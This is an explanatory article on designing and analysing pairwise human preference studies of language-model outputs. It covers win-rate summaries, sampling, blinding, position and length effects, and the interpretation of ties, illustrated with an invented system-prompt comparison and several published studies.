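# Analysing pairwise human preferences between model outputs: ties, inattentive raters and breakdowns

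## What a pairwise preference study measures

A pairwise preference study evaluates text-generating systems by having people read a request and two outputs that answer it, then pick the output they prefer or say that neither is better. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the method to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgment and cite studies in which it made teachers' marking of student writing more consistent. Its use in evaluating large language models spread through Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) places the site within a wider move away from scoring outputs against a reference answer, because such scoring works poorly for open-ended requests.

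Both outputs can come from the same model under different instructions. Developers usually steer a model with a system prompt, which is fixed text they place before the user's message, and they want to know whether a new prompt works better than the old one or none at all. A *prompting condition* is a fixed way of instructing the model. The *request* is the user's message, which is the same under both conditions. For example, if a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the model might write a page with no system prompt but four sentences with one that tells it to be brief. A *rater* reads both outputs without knowing which condition produced which, and gives a *judgment*: first better, second better, or tie. A judgment that one output is better is *decisive*.

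*Command A* (2025), a report by the company Cohere on its model of that name, describes a more detailed procedure. Raters first score each output from 1 to 5. They then compare the two outputs on a five-point scale, which runs from "much better" for one, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. The analysts merge the strong and weak preferences into plain wins and losses. One such evaluation covers 800 samples and uses about 65 raters.

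### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Asking people to compare two outputs can give more accurate comparisons than asking them to score each one, even though two scores can be turned into a ranking and a ranking can't be turned back into scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 online workers randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. In all seven, comparisons derived from the numbers contained more errors than direct comparisons, and comparing was faster. For distances between cities, the error rate was 46% for the derived comparisons and 17% for the direct ones. For the originality and clarity of advertising taglines, a task closer to judging prose, the rates were 31% and 29%, and "error" meant only disagreement between workers.

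Evidence from text evaluation is more mixed. In the study by Song and colleagues, professional translators agreed slightly more when they chose between two translations than when they marked errors in one at a time (0.238 against 0.218 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement), and choosing cost about a third less. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, found pairwise comparison the slowest of four quantitative methods, at 61 minutes per participant against 26 for direct rating. Much of that gap arose because participants judged all 28 possible pairs of eight texts on every criterion, whereas a study of two prompting conditions has one pair per request. But each comparison carries little information, and Popp and colleagues estimated, from five participants per method, that comparison would need far more participants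 than rating to detect the same differences.

### Three summaries of the same judgments

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether a new system prompt beats its baseline. It collects 100 requests and saves one output from each condition for each request. Sixty raters give 20 judgments each, for a total of 1,200, or 12 for every request. Raters prefer the new system prompt's output in 500 judgments, prefer the baseline's in 400 and declare a tie in 300.

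*W* is the number of wins for the new condition, *L* the number of losses, *T* the number of ties and *N* the total number of judgments. The *decisive win rate*, *W*/(*W* + *L*), leaves ties out. The *half-vote score*, (*W* + *T*/2)/*N*, counts each tie as half a win. The *net preference*, (*W* − *L*)/*N*, is the surplus of wins over losses as a share of all judgments. In a real study, *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, Li and Wu (2026) kept the base model fixed and compared an existing way of managing a fictional character's memory and prompts with a revised one. In 600 blinded judgments, the revised version had 294 wins, 187 ties and 119 losses.

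| Summary | Formula | Invented study | Li and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | 500/900 = 55.6% | 71.2% |
| Half-vote score | (*W* + *T*/2) / *N* | 650/1,200 = 54.2% | 64.6% |
| Net preference | (*W* − *L*) / *N* | 100/1,200 = 8.3 points | 29.2 points |

The half-vote score and the net preference are the same measurement on two scales. Since *N* = *W* + *T* + *L*, the numerator *W* + *T*/2 equals (*N* + *W* − *L*)/2. Dividing by *N* gives

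half-vote score = 1/2 + (net preference)/2.

In the invented study, half of 8.3 points is 4.2, and adding that to 50 gives the 54.2% in the table. Readers can therefore calculate either figure from the other, but to calculate the decisive win rate from either they also need the share of ties.

The term "win rate" has no settled meaning. Cohere's win rate is the half-vote score. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties and uses the probability that underlies the decisive win rate. Li and Wu also report an "overall win rate", wins divided by all judgments, which is 49.0% for a system that won well over twice as often as it lost. In the invented study it is 41.7%, which a hurried reader would mistake for a defeat. Net preference is called "Net Gain" in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a paper on AI search. Medical statisticians, who compare patients'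 outcomes in pairs, call it the win difference or net benefit, as *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) explains. They also use the win ratio, wins divided by losses, which is 1.25 in the invented study.

### Which requests, which raters, which outputs

Those percentages describe the 1,200 judgments the team collected, but the team wants to learn about judgments it didn't collect. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*, and *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in a sociology journal, argues that researchers should state it in terms that exist outside any statistical model. "Users prefer the new system prompt" is too vague to meet that standard.

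The estimand for the invented study could be the net preference for the new condition in the whole population. This is the average score we would get by repeating the following procedure endlessly. We draw a request at random from those that users sent the assistant last month, and the model writes a fresh output under each condition. We then show both outputs to a randomly drawn user and record +1 if the user prefers the new condition, −1 if they prefer the baseline and 0 for a tie.

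Each of the three draws can go wrong separately. A win rate applies to a particular mix of requests, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) defines it only relative to a stated distribution of queries and a stated source of preferences. If the team made up its 100 requests at a whiteboard, the 8.3-point result applies only to requests of that kind.

Raters can differ from users in the same way. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are older and more often female, while the crowdworkers rating it tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. The HUMAINE project, presented in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), recruits raters by demographic group and then adjusts the results to census figures. This adjustment is right for claims about the general public, but it weights the results to the wrong population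 when a product's users differ from the public.

People often forget that the outputs are themselves a sample. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request under the same condition yields a different text each time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) therefore writes the win rate as an average over both requests and the outputs each model might produce. In the invented study, all 12 raters of a request read the same saved pair of outputs. If the baseline happened to write an unusually poor answer to the carpet question, all 12 judged that answer, and adding more raters would not have corrected for it.

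### More people prefer it, or it is better on average

A pairwise judgment records which output a rater prefers but not by how much, so even a perfectly estimated net preference doesn't measure the average difference in benefit. Suppose ten raters compare a new output with a baseline. Six find the new output slightly better, by 1 point on some scale of benefit. Four find the baseline much better, by 5 points, perhaps because the new output dropped a step they needed. The new output wins 60% of the judgments, yet the average change in benefit is (6 × 1 − 4 × 5)/10, or −1.4 points.

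If ties involve no difference on average, the win ratio is how many times larger the average loss must be than the average win for the two to cancel out. In the invented study, with 500 wins and 400 losses, the ratio is 1.25, so slightly harmful losses and trivial wins would be enough. In Li and Wu's data it is about 2.5, so their result would hold even if losses were considerably larger than wins.

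Economists and computer scientists who study voting know this problem well. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the voters slightly prefer option *a* but value both options at about 1/2, while the other half value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The vote is tied, but the total benefit from *b* is about three times that from *a*.

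Pairwise votes only partly reflect how strongly people prefer an output, even if people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, using a model that makes that assumption. However much someone gains from an output, the probability of choosing it cannot exceed 1. They construct a population in which a small minority gains a lot from one option, a large majority gains a little from the alternatives, and every comparison comes out even. The minority's option is then better on average by a factor that grows with how sharply choices respond to benefit; at a sharpness of 5 in their model, the factor is about 2.5. If each person makes only one comparison, the data cannot reveal this difference, however many people take part.

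The same gap exists for a single rater when judgments are combined across outputs. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) treat a text generator as a lottery that draws one text from all those it might write in response to a request. Raters compare individual draws, but a developer has to choose between lotteries. A new system prompt might make 95 answers in 100 a little crisper and put a dangerous drug dose into the other five. It could win 95% of the comparisons, and a sensible person could still refuse to use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hold that there is no canonical way to derive a preference over systems from preferences over outputs, since one person may count head-to-head wins while another looks at each system's worst output.

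Their remedy is to have raters read several outputs from each system and then state the percentage chance that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 crowdworkers and five story sources (four sizes of the GPT-3 model and a human). The method recovered all five of the orderings they expected, while averaged ratings on a five-point scale recovered two. The test did not include pairwise judgments, so we don't know how those would have performed.

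The average of −1.4 above assumes that one point means the same to every rater. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a shared scale does not guarantee this, since one person may score everything between 0 and 10 out of 100 and another between 90 and 100. Graded answers such as "much better" recover some of the information about strength of preference that a simple choice between outputs leaves out. Cohere found that using all five grades did not change how its models ranked. This is mildly reassuring, though grades could still change the result of a close comparison between two prompts.

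### What raters overlook

Raters can also prefer an output for the wrong reasons, because they judge what they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of outputs and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less.

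In a second experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues varied the outputs with system prompts that the raters never saw, one of which told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They then checked a subset of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the output was more assertive. Assertiveness and perceived quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68. Raters scored the outputs from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between them, but they saw the outputs two at a time, and choosing a winner doesn't require checking facts either. So a system prompt that only made the model sound more confident could plausibly produce an 8.3-point net preference without improving accuracy, or even while reducing it.

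Accuracy therefore needs a separate measurement by people with the time and knowledge to check it. Li and Wu counted errors separately from preferences and found that the share of replies with a confirmed fault, such as contradicting an established event in the story, fell from 14.0% to 4.9%.

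## Designing a fair comparison between two prompting conditions

A comparison of two prompting conditions is fair if the instruction is the only systematic difference between the two sides. Any other difference, such as a newer model version or a better screen position for one side, affects the win rate and looks like an effect of the instruction. Analysis can rarely correct for this afterwards, so the design has to prevent it.

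### Sampling the requests

The best source of requests is a random sample from a log of real messages, because an invented list doesn't represent any larger set of requests. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) started from questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical AI product, during one week in June 2026. They removed follow-up messages, questions not in English and tasks such as translation, then drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. Their results therefore don't cover follow-up messages, and an average over everything physicians ask would need to weight each specialty by its share of real questions.

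The requests in a log also depend on the product that collected them. Feng and colleagues note that physicians may take certain kinds of question to a specialised tool. In the invented study, people who used the assistant last month had learnt what it did well under the baseline prompt, and some had probably stopped asking for things it did less well.

When each request is expensive to judge, a small random sample can miss whole kinds of work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare outputs that one model wrote under prompts meant to produce three levels of quality. They chose 30 of 100 legal tasks to balance complexity, practice area and task type. Balancing the tasks guarantees coverage, but the average then describes the balanced set rather than a law firm's workload. However a team chooses its requests, it should fix the list before generating any output.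 Otherwise someone will be tempted to drop the requests on which the new prompt does badly.

### Holding the model and its settings fixed

The team should run both conditions on the same model version and generate outputs over the same period, alternating between conditions, because companies update hosted models. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, compared web applications that three AI systems built from the same 96 descriptions. They generated one system's applications around September 5, 2025, and the other two systems' applications around September 28. Any update in those three weeks would count for or against a system. This is a modest concern when comparing whole products, but an update could easily have a larger effect than a change of system prompt.

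Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, should also match. Feng and colleagues set it to 0 for the general-purpose models they tested, which removes most of the randomness. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chat assistants act on needs that users only imply, used 0.7 on both sides. If the product will run at 0.7, the study should too, since at temperature 0 raters would judge text that most users never receive.

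A limit on output length can bias the comparison. If the new prompt produces longer outputs and the limit cuts some of them off mid-sentence, raters will mark those outputs down and the prompt will seem worse than it is. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of whether a model still makes certain disclosures after training in a new style. The researchers set a generous limit because cutting outputs short could have removed disclosures from the ends of sentences, which would have looked like an effect of the training. They also checked that no output had reached the limit.

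The comparison also needs a rule for failed outputs. Ortiz and colleagues had 1,986 comparisons from raters who passed their quality checks, but analysed only the 1,071 in which both applications appeared on the screen. Their win rates therefore measure which application people prefer when both load. If a new system prompt sometimes caused an empty answer or a needless refusal, leaving out those pairs would hide these failures.

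### One output or several

Suppose the baseline in the invented study recommends bleach, which ruins wool, in one of every five answers to the carpet question. If the saved answer that all 12 raters read is one of these, the new condition will probably win nearly all their judgments. If it isn't, the new condition might lose most of them. Because all 12 judgments involve the same baseline answer, the effect of the prompting condition on that request is completely confounded with the effect of which answer happened to be saved.

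Over 100 requests, both conditions get some unusually good and bad outputs, and these tend to cancel out. Sampling one output per condition for each request can therefore give an unbiased average over requests, though a noisier one than sampling several. It can't support a claim about any single request.

To separate the two, the team could save three outputs per condition for each request and show each of the three resulting pairs to four raters. That still takes 1,200 judgments. If the new condition won easily on one carpet pair and lost on the other two, the team would know that draws matter a lot there. Let *R* be the number of requests, *k* the number of pairs of draws per request, *V*<sub>request</sub> the variance in true net preference between requests, and *V*<sub>draw</sub> the variance that comes from the draw. Leaving aside disagreement between raters, the variance of the overall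 net preference is

(*V*<sub>request</sub> + *V*<sub>draw</sub>/*k*) / *R*.

Drawing more outputs per request reduces only the variance from differences between draws, while adding requests also reduces the variance from differences between requests. If the two variances are equal, going from one draw per request to three cuts the total variance of the estimate by a third, and tripling the number of requests cuts it by two thirds. Extra draws are therefore most useful when requests are scarce, as with Yang and colleagues' legal tasks, or when the team wants to know about particular requests.

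Random variation in output quality averages out only if nobody picks which outputs to compare. Suppose the two prompts are equally good, and the team generates three outputs with the new prompt, keeps the best, and compares it with a single output from the baseline. Each of the four outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the best one comes from the new prompt three times in four. If raters share the team's taste and declare no ties, the new prompt wins 75% of comparisons despite being no better than the baseline.

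Keeping the best of three on both sides removes that bias but changes the estimand, because the study then measures a service in which someone reads three drafts and sends the best one. If a prompt produces a dangerous drug dose in five answers out of 100, raters would see one only when all three drafts contained one, about once in 8,000 requests. Reweighting can't recover the original estimand, since nobody knows how likely the person choosing was to pick each draft. Using a script to save the first output avoids the problem.

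### Hiding the condition

Raters who know which output is new may favour it for its novelty or to please the team. Even without labels, they may recognise the source from the output itself. Feng and colleagues showed all answers in the same typeface and layout. Their main analysis used physicians who saw the text without citations, because the choice and style of citations might have revealed which system wrote an answer. The statistician worked with scrambled system names, which prevented bias towards either system.

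Even so, some physicians may have recognised the style of a tool they used every day. OpenEvidence's net preference for accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an account and 22.6 among those without one. Recognition could explain the gap, but so could existing preferences, since physicians who like OpenEvidence's kind of answer are more likely to open an account.

Full blinding is often impossible when the new prompt visibly changes the outputs. If the new prompt includes a request for brevity, raters will notice after a few pairs that one answer in each pair is always short. They needn't know that the team hopes the short one will win, and the instructions shouldn't suggest it.

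### Left and right

Some raters favour the output on one side of the screen, whatever it contains. If the new condition always appeared on that side, it would get extra votes because of its position. Randomising the position for each judgment prevents this, and putting each condition on each side equally often is better still. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a comparison of ways for AI companions to use their memory of a user, put the baseline first in exactly 40 of the 80 pairs for each model.

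For each request in the invented study, six of the 12 raters saw the new condition's output on the left and the other six saw it on the right. The judgments split as follows.

| Position of the new condition (invented study) | Wins | Losses | Ties | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 280 | 170 | 150 | +18.3 points |
| Right | 220 | 230 | 150 | −1.7 points |
| Both | 500 | 400 | 300 | +8.3 points |

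A team would have reported an 18.3-point win for the new output if it had always placed that output on the left, and a slight loss if it had always placed it on the right.

A statistical model can estimate the pull of position with a left/right term. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (a 2026 review) likens such a term to home-field advantage in sport. The Bradley–Terry model turns wins and losses into strengths, and with two conditions it reduces to a short equation for the decisive judgments:

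log(wins/losses) = *β* + *δs*,

where *s* is +1 when the new condition is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The logarithm is log(280/170) = 0.499 in the first case and log(220/230) = −0.044 in the second. The condition effect *β* is their average, 0.227, and the position effect *δ* is half their difference, 0.272. Converted back into probabilities, *β* gives a decisive win rate of 55.7%, and *δ* means that the left-hand output would win 56.8% of decisive judgments between two equally good outputs.

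Because the positions were balanced, the adjusted win rate hardly differs from the raw 55.6%. The position term matters more when the positions are unbalanced. For example, if a software fault had deleted a random half of the judgments in which the new condition appeared on the right, the raw net preference would have risen from 8.3 to 11.7 points, but the expected value of *β* would have stayed the same.

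*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests language models as judges, points out that a study can't estimate *δ* if it shows every pair in only one order. Reversing the order changed the winner in just under 9% of pairs in each of two studies, but the direction of the changes differed between them, so it would be unsafe to borrow a correction from an earlier study. People may be less prone to the problem than models. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters chose the second output almost exactly half the time, while one model judge chose it over 60% of the time. But an overall split near half can also occur when individual raters lean in opposite directions, so randomising the order is still worthwhile, and it takes almost no effort.

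### Assigning pairs and wording the question

Researchers should also assign requests to raters at random. If raters pick their own, programmers may take the coding questions, and researchers can't tell whether a difference in preferences comes from the kind of request or the kind of rater. Feng and colleagues wanted specialists to judge their own field, so they matched each physician to a specialty and then assigned questions at random within it. In the invented study, a script assigns the requests and shuffles their order for each rater, so that the same requests don't always come last, when raters are tired.

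The wording of the question determines what a preference means. Feng and colleagues asked five separate questions, including which response was more factually accurate and which was more useful for providing high-quality care. OpenEvidence's net preference was 24.7 points on accuracy and 38.8 on the quality of sources. A single question about which answer was "better" would have let each physician weigh these qualities differently. "Which answer would you rather receive?" suits the invented study because its estimand concerns what users prefer. "Which answer is clearer and more concise?" would favour any prompt that asks for concision.

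The answer buttons should be symmetrical, with none selected in advance, and the team must decide whether to offer a tie. Questions about specific qualities can wait until the rater has given an overall preference. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, made raters listen to both recordings, then locked their overall choice before asking about six specific qualities so that they couldn't change it to match their later answers.

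### If the new prompt makes outputs longer

People often prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found this for medical answers, even when the longer answer was no better on safety-related criteria. If the invented study's new prompt also makes outputs longer, some of its 8.3 points may come from length alone, and a sceptic will ask the team to "control for length".

When one prompt produces longer outputs, whether to adjust for length depends on what the team wants to know. Length is a *mediator* here, because the prompt changes the length, which can then affect raters' preferences. A confounder would influence both which condition an output comes from and how raters judge it, and length can't do the first because the team assigned the conditions before the outputs were written. If the team is deciding whether to ship the prompt, it should leave the length effect in, since users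 will receive the longer outputs. It should remove the effect if it wants to know whether the prompt improves the content apart from adding words. That question makes sense if the team suspects that raters reward padding, or if it plans to cap the length anyway.

The usual way to adjust for length is to add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, next to the left/right term. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this, along with differences in formatting, for votes on a French site where people compare models. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does it for 2,038 votes on data analyses written by AI agents. The report with more words won 68.3% of the time, but the estimated effect of length depended heavily on what else was adjusted for. After adjustment for which models were competing, a one-standard-deviation advantage in words multiplied the odds of winning by 1.28. After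 further adjustment for eight other features, including figures, tables and running time, the multiplier was 0.81, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26, so no clear link with word count remained.

The adjustment is even less reliable for prompting conditions. If the new prompt lengthens almost every output, few pairs have outputs of equal length, and the statistical model has to extrapolate. The pairs that do match may also be unusual, such as those where the baseline gave a rambling answer. In the Korean study, this kind of adjustment reversed the sign of the estimated effect. The researchers concluded that they had over-adjusted, since length was itself a result of the training.

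They then controlled length experimentally, telling each version of the model to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and comparing versions by assigned length, regardless of actual length. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap in disclosures. As they point out, this shows that length is sufficient to produce most of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the original training worked through length.

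The invented study could borrow the method by adding a third condition, the baseline plus an instruction to write as much as the new prompt typically produces. Comparing the new prompt with the plain baseline would measure its total effect, and comparing it with the lengthened baseline would measure its effect at roughly equal length. The team could also check whether its raters reward padding by showing them pairs in which one answer expands the other without adding facts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes 50 such pairs, and three of the model judges tested there tended to prefer the padded version.

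Formatting raises the same choice. If the new prompt produces bullet points and users will see them as bullet points, they are part of the effect being measured. If the product shows plain text, raters should see plain text too.

### One model with and without a rubric

The human study by Harfi and colleagues follows most of these steps on a small scale. They used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in invented conversations where the user has just signalled that a task is finished. In the baseline condition, the model replied without a rubric. In the other, it received a system instruction containing a rubric for that conversation, which described passing, partial and failing replies. A passing reply used a detail the user had mentioned earlier to offer help with what came next.

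The researchers generated one output per condition for each of 191 such moments and sampled 80 moments for human judgment. The sample included every moment where an automated judge had given the baseline reply a pass or partial credit, and 45 of the 156 failures. Eight paid online raters saw the two replies side by side. A scrambling function set the order for each rater and item. The raters gave 146 judgments, 144 of them decisive, and preferred the rubric condition in 115 of the decisive ones (79.9%). Weighting the pass, partial-credit and fail groups by their shares of the original 191 raises this only to about 81%.

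The 95% interval runs from 74.1% to 85.5%. Harfi and colleagues calculated it by randomly resampling the items 10,000 times, keeping all judgments of an item together. The interval therefore reflects how much the result might vary with different conversations, but not with different raters, because the eight raters were not resampled.

That omission matters because there were so few raters. Six of the eight chose the rubric condition at least 80% of the time, one split evenly over six judgments, and one, who worked very fast, mostly chose the baseline. So six of the seven who leaned either way leaned towards the rubric. If raters were equally likely to lean in either direction, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. This test is crude because it ignores how strongly each rater leaned. The data show that most of these eight people strongly preferred the rubric replies,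 but eight people are too few to estimate precisely what share of a wider public would, and all eight had passed a screening for a university degree and experience with AI tasks.

Two design choices also limit what the result shows. Raters used buttons to choose which response was "more helpful and proactive", and this wording favours the rubric condition because the rubric told the model to be proactive. The rubric was also written separately for each conversation, whereas a deployed system prompt would have to work for all of them. Harfi and colleagues add that the rubric may have worked partly by signalling to the model that someone would score its reply.

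### More raters and a finer scale

Feng and colleagues' study is much larger, with 149 physicians, 620 questions and 1,156 comparisons. It covered many questions with few ratings each, about two on average. OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points in accuracy. Resampling the questions gives an interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points for that lead, and resampling the physicians gives 18.4 to 30.7, so the lead doesn't depend on a handful of people. A team with eight raters would learn little from the same check.

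The survey went to 12,000 physicians, but about 1.2% completed it, so who chose to take part could still have affected the results. OpenEvidence, whose product won, collected the data and paid the respondents, though the researchers who planned and carried out the analysis had no affiliation with the company.

The physicians used the same five-point scale as Cohere's raters, so the researchers could recount the results with only strong preferences as wins and losses. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy then fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points. The three buttons that Harfi and colleagues used don't allow such a recount. However, the systems that the physicians compared differed in their models, tools and instructions, so we can't attribute the lead to any one of these. Harfi and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the instruction.

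## What a tie can mean

In the invented study, raters declared 300 ties, three times the new prompt's lead of 100 judgments. A tie records that a rater named no winner, but not why. The team could use either prompt if both answers to the carpet question were excellent, but shouldn't use either one yet if both answers would ruin the carpet. The table lists six reasons for a tie, with an example of each and a way to detect it.

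| Reason for the tie | Example pair | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible difference | The user asks for the capital of Australia. One output is "Canberra" and the other is "It's Canberra". | Add a "no real difference" button. |
| Both good | The user wants a birthday message for a colleague. One output is funny, the other is warm, and either would do. | Add a "both good" button. |
| Both bad | For red wine on a wool carpet, one output recommends bleach and the other a wire brush. | Add a "both bad" button. |
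| A trade-off the rater can't settle | One explanation of a lease is clear but omits the notice period. The other includes it but is hard to follow. | Ask whether each output is better in some way, and how. |
| A rater who seldom commits | One soup recipe leaves out when to add the lentils. Most raters choose the complete recipe, but this one ties, as on most pairs. | Ask which output the rater would choose if they had to, and compare their tie rate with other people's. |
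| A rater who isn't reading | One output explains how to remove a wine stain. The other suggests wines for dinner. The rater ties within three seconds. | Include an attention check, a pair with an obvious right answer. |

Adding buttons for different kinds of tie separates only the reasons that raters recognise and will admit to. Raters who didn't read the outputs are unlikely to say so, and those who rarely pick a winner may sincerely believe that most pairs are equal.

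Several of these reasons appear in research on moral choices. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney and let them answer "flip a coin". Of 132 people who each saw 40 pairs, 26 never chose the coin. For the other 106, the researchers fitted formulas that each represented a different reason for indecision. The formula based on a small difference between the patients fitted 29 people best, and the one based on both options being attractive fitted 22 best. A general-purpose neural network, which doesn't represent any particular reason, fitted another 30 best. No single reason accounted for everyone, though each fit used only 20 answers and is therefore unreliable for any one person.

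Raters can separate "both good" from "both bad" fairly reliably when the criterion is clear. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 100 pairs as first better, second better, both good or both bad. Each annotator declared between 41 and 53 ties and used both tie labels often. All three chose the same label on 70 pairs. Agreement would probably be lower for birthday messages, where taste matters more.

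The extra buttons need careful wording. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a single button for "both bad / cannot judge", so its data can't distinguish two wrong answers from a pair that nobody could assess. *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, separates these cases with "both good", "both bad" and a label for incomprehensible requests. It also tells raters to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". That instruction presumably lowers the tie rate, so comparing tie rates between studies is risky without knowing what the raters were told.

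Another option is to ask raters which outputs are acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares making raters pick one option with letting them select every option they consider reasonable. Picking one captures less information when the question has more than one defensible answer. In a pairwise study, raters could first choose a winner or a tie, then tick each output they would be happy to receive, so that two ticks would mean "both good" and none "both bad".

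### Do ties mean that two systems are close?

Many model leaderboards treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. A win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, while a tie moves the two ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned this practice using three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on answers from search systems and 30,000 on conversations about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties.

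The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates after draws raised prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Randomly skipping the same number of updates made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes. The gain could mean that draws have little to do with how closely matched the models are, or only that the usual update after a draw moves the ratings too far.

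Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5, to find out what makes a draw likely. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on requests that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. If the usual draw rate is 35%, a ratio of 1.37 raises it to about 48%. The likely reason is that almost any model can answer an easy request, such as naming the capital of Australia. The gap between the models' ratings mattered much less. The chance of a draw was roughly constant except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where the ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

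Lee also used votes from Chatbot Arena and found a much stronger link between tie rate and closeness. Lee measured how close two models were by the margin, the distance between the pair's decisive win rate and 50%. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

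Lee has one data point for each pair of models, averaged over hundreds of requests, while Tang and colleagues start from single votes. This difference may explain part of the conflict, because a single tie can be hard to predict from the rating gap even if closely rated models tie more often on average. But it can't explain the whole conflict, because Tang and colleagues also grouped their votes by the size of the gap. If closely rated models tied twice as often, that should have been visible in those groups.

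The range of gaps probably matters more. Lee's main analysis covers 34 pairs, many of them lopsided. The stronger model won a median of 82% of decisive votes, and only six pairs were within 10 points of even. In the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard extension of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties, the tie rate rises only gradually as two systems become more evenly matched. If evenly matched systems tie 35% of the time, the predicted rate is still 32% when one side wins three-quarters of decisive votes, and 29% when it wins 82%. The nearly flat pattern that Tang and colleagues found is therefore what we'd expect if few of their votes involved such lopsided pairs.

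Lee's tie rates fall faster than this model predicts. Starting from 21.1% for close pairs, the model predicts about 17% at the median margin, well above Lee's overall median of 11.4%. Differences in the data might account for the rest. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training models with ties, reports that ties make up 29.4% of a public set of Chatbot Arena votes. Requiring 200 decisive votes favours pairs with few ties, and leaving out "both bad" votes would also lower the count. Tang and colleagues' measure of closeness differs too, because a model's rating depends on its results against every opponent. Any error in the ratings would make a real link with ties harder to detect. Running both analyses on the same votes, with the same definition of a tie, would show how much each difference matters.

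A study of two prompts has only one pair of conditions, so a correlation across many pairs can't explain why particular judgments in it were ties, but it does allow a rough comparison. The two prompts in the invented study would count as close by Lee's standard, with a decisive win rate of 55.6%, and their tie rate of 25% is not far from the 21.1% median for such pairs.

### The question and the rater

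Tie rates also depend on what the study asks. HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then chose the better model or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* explains that an algorithm chose pairs whose results were hard to predict, so these contests were probably closer than random pairings.

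Raters chose a tie in 10% of the overall judgments, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The researchers suggest that the models may have become similar on safety, or that open-ended conversations don't reveal these qualities. The second explanation seems plausible for many of the conversations, since nearly 9% were about sports and almost 8% about cooking. Someone who has discussed football with two chatbots has little basis for comparing their ethics. A "can't tell from this conversation" button would separate raters who lacked evidence from those who found both models equally trustworthy.

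Overall ties rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. The researchers infer that the qualities distinguishing models for younger people are less noticeable to other groups. Older people may also be more willing to declare a tie.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers a later run of the project up to June 2026, offers evidence that some people tie more readily than others. Prolific tried to predict whether someone would tie, and scored the predictor by how often it ranked a random tie above a random decisive judgment. Guessing would score 0.5. The score rose from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the predictor could use the person's own history, but most ties remained hard to predict.

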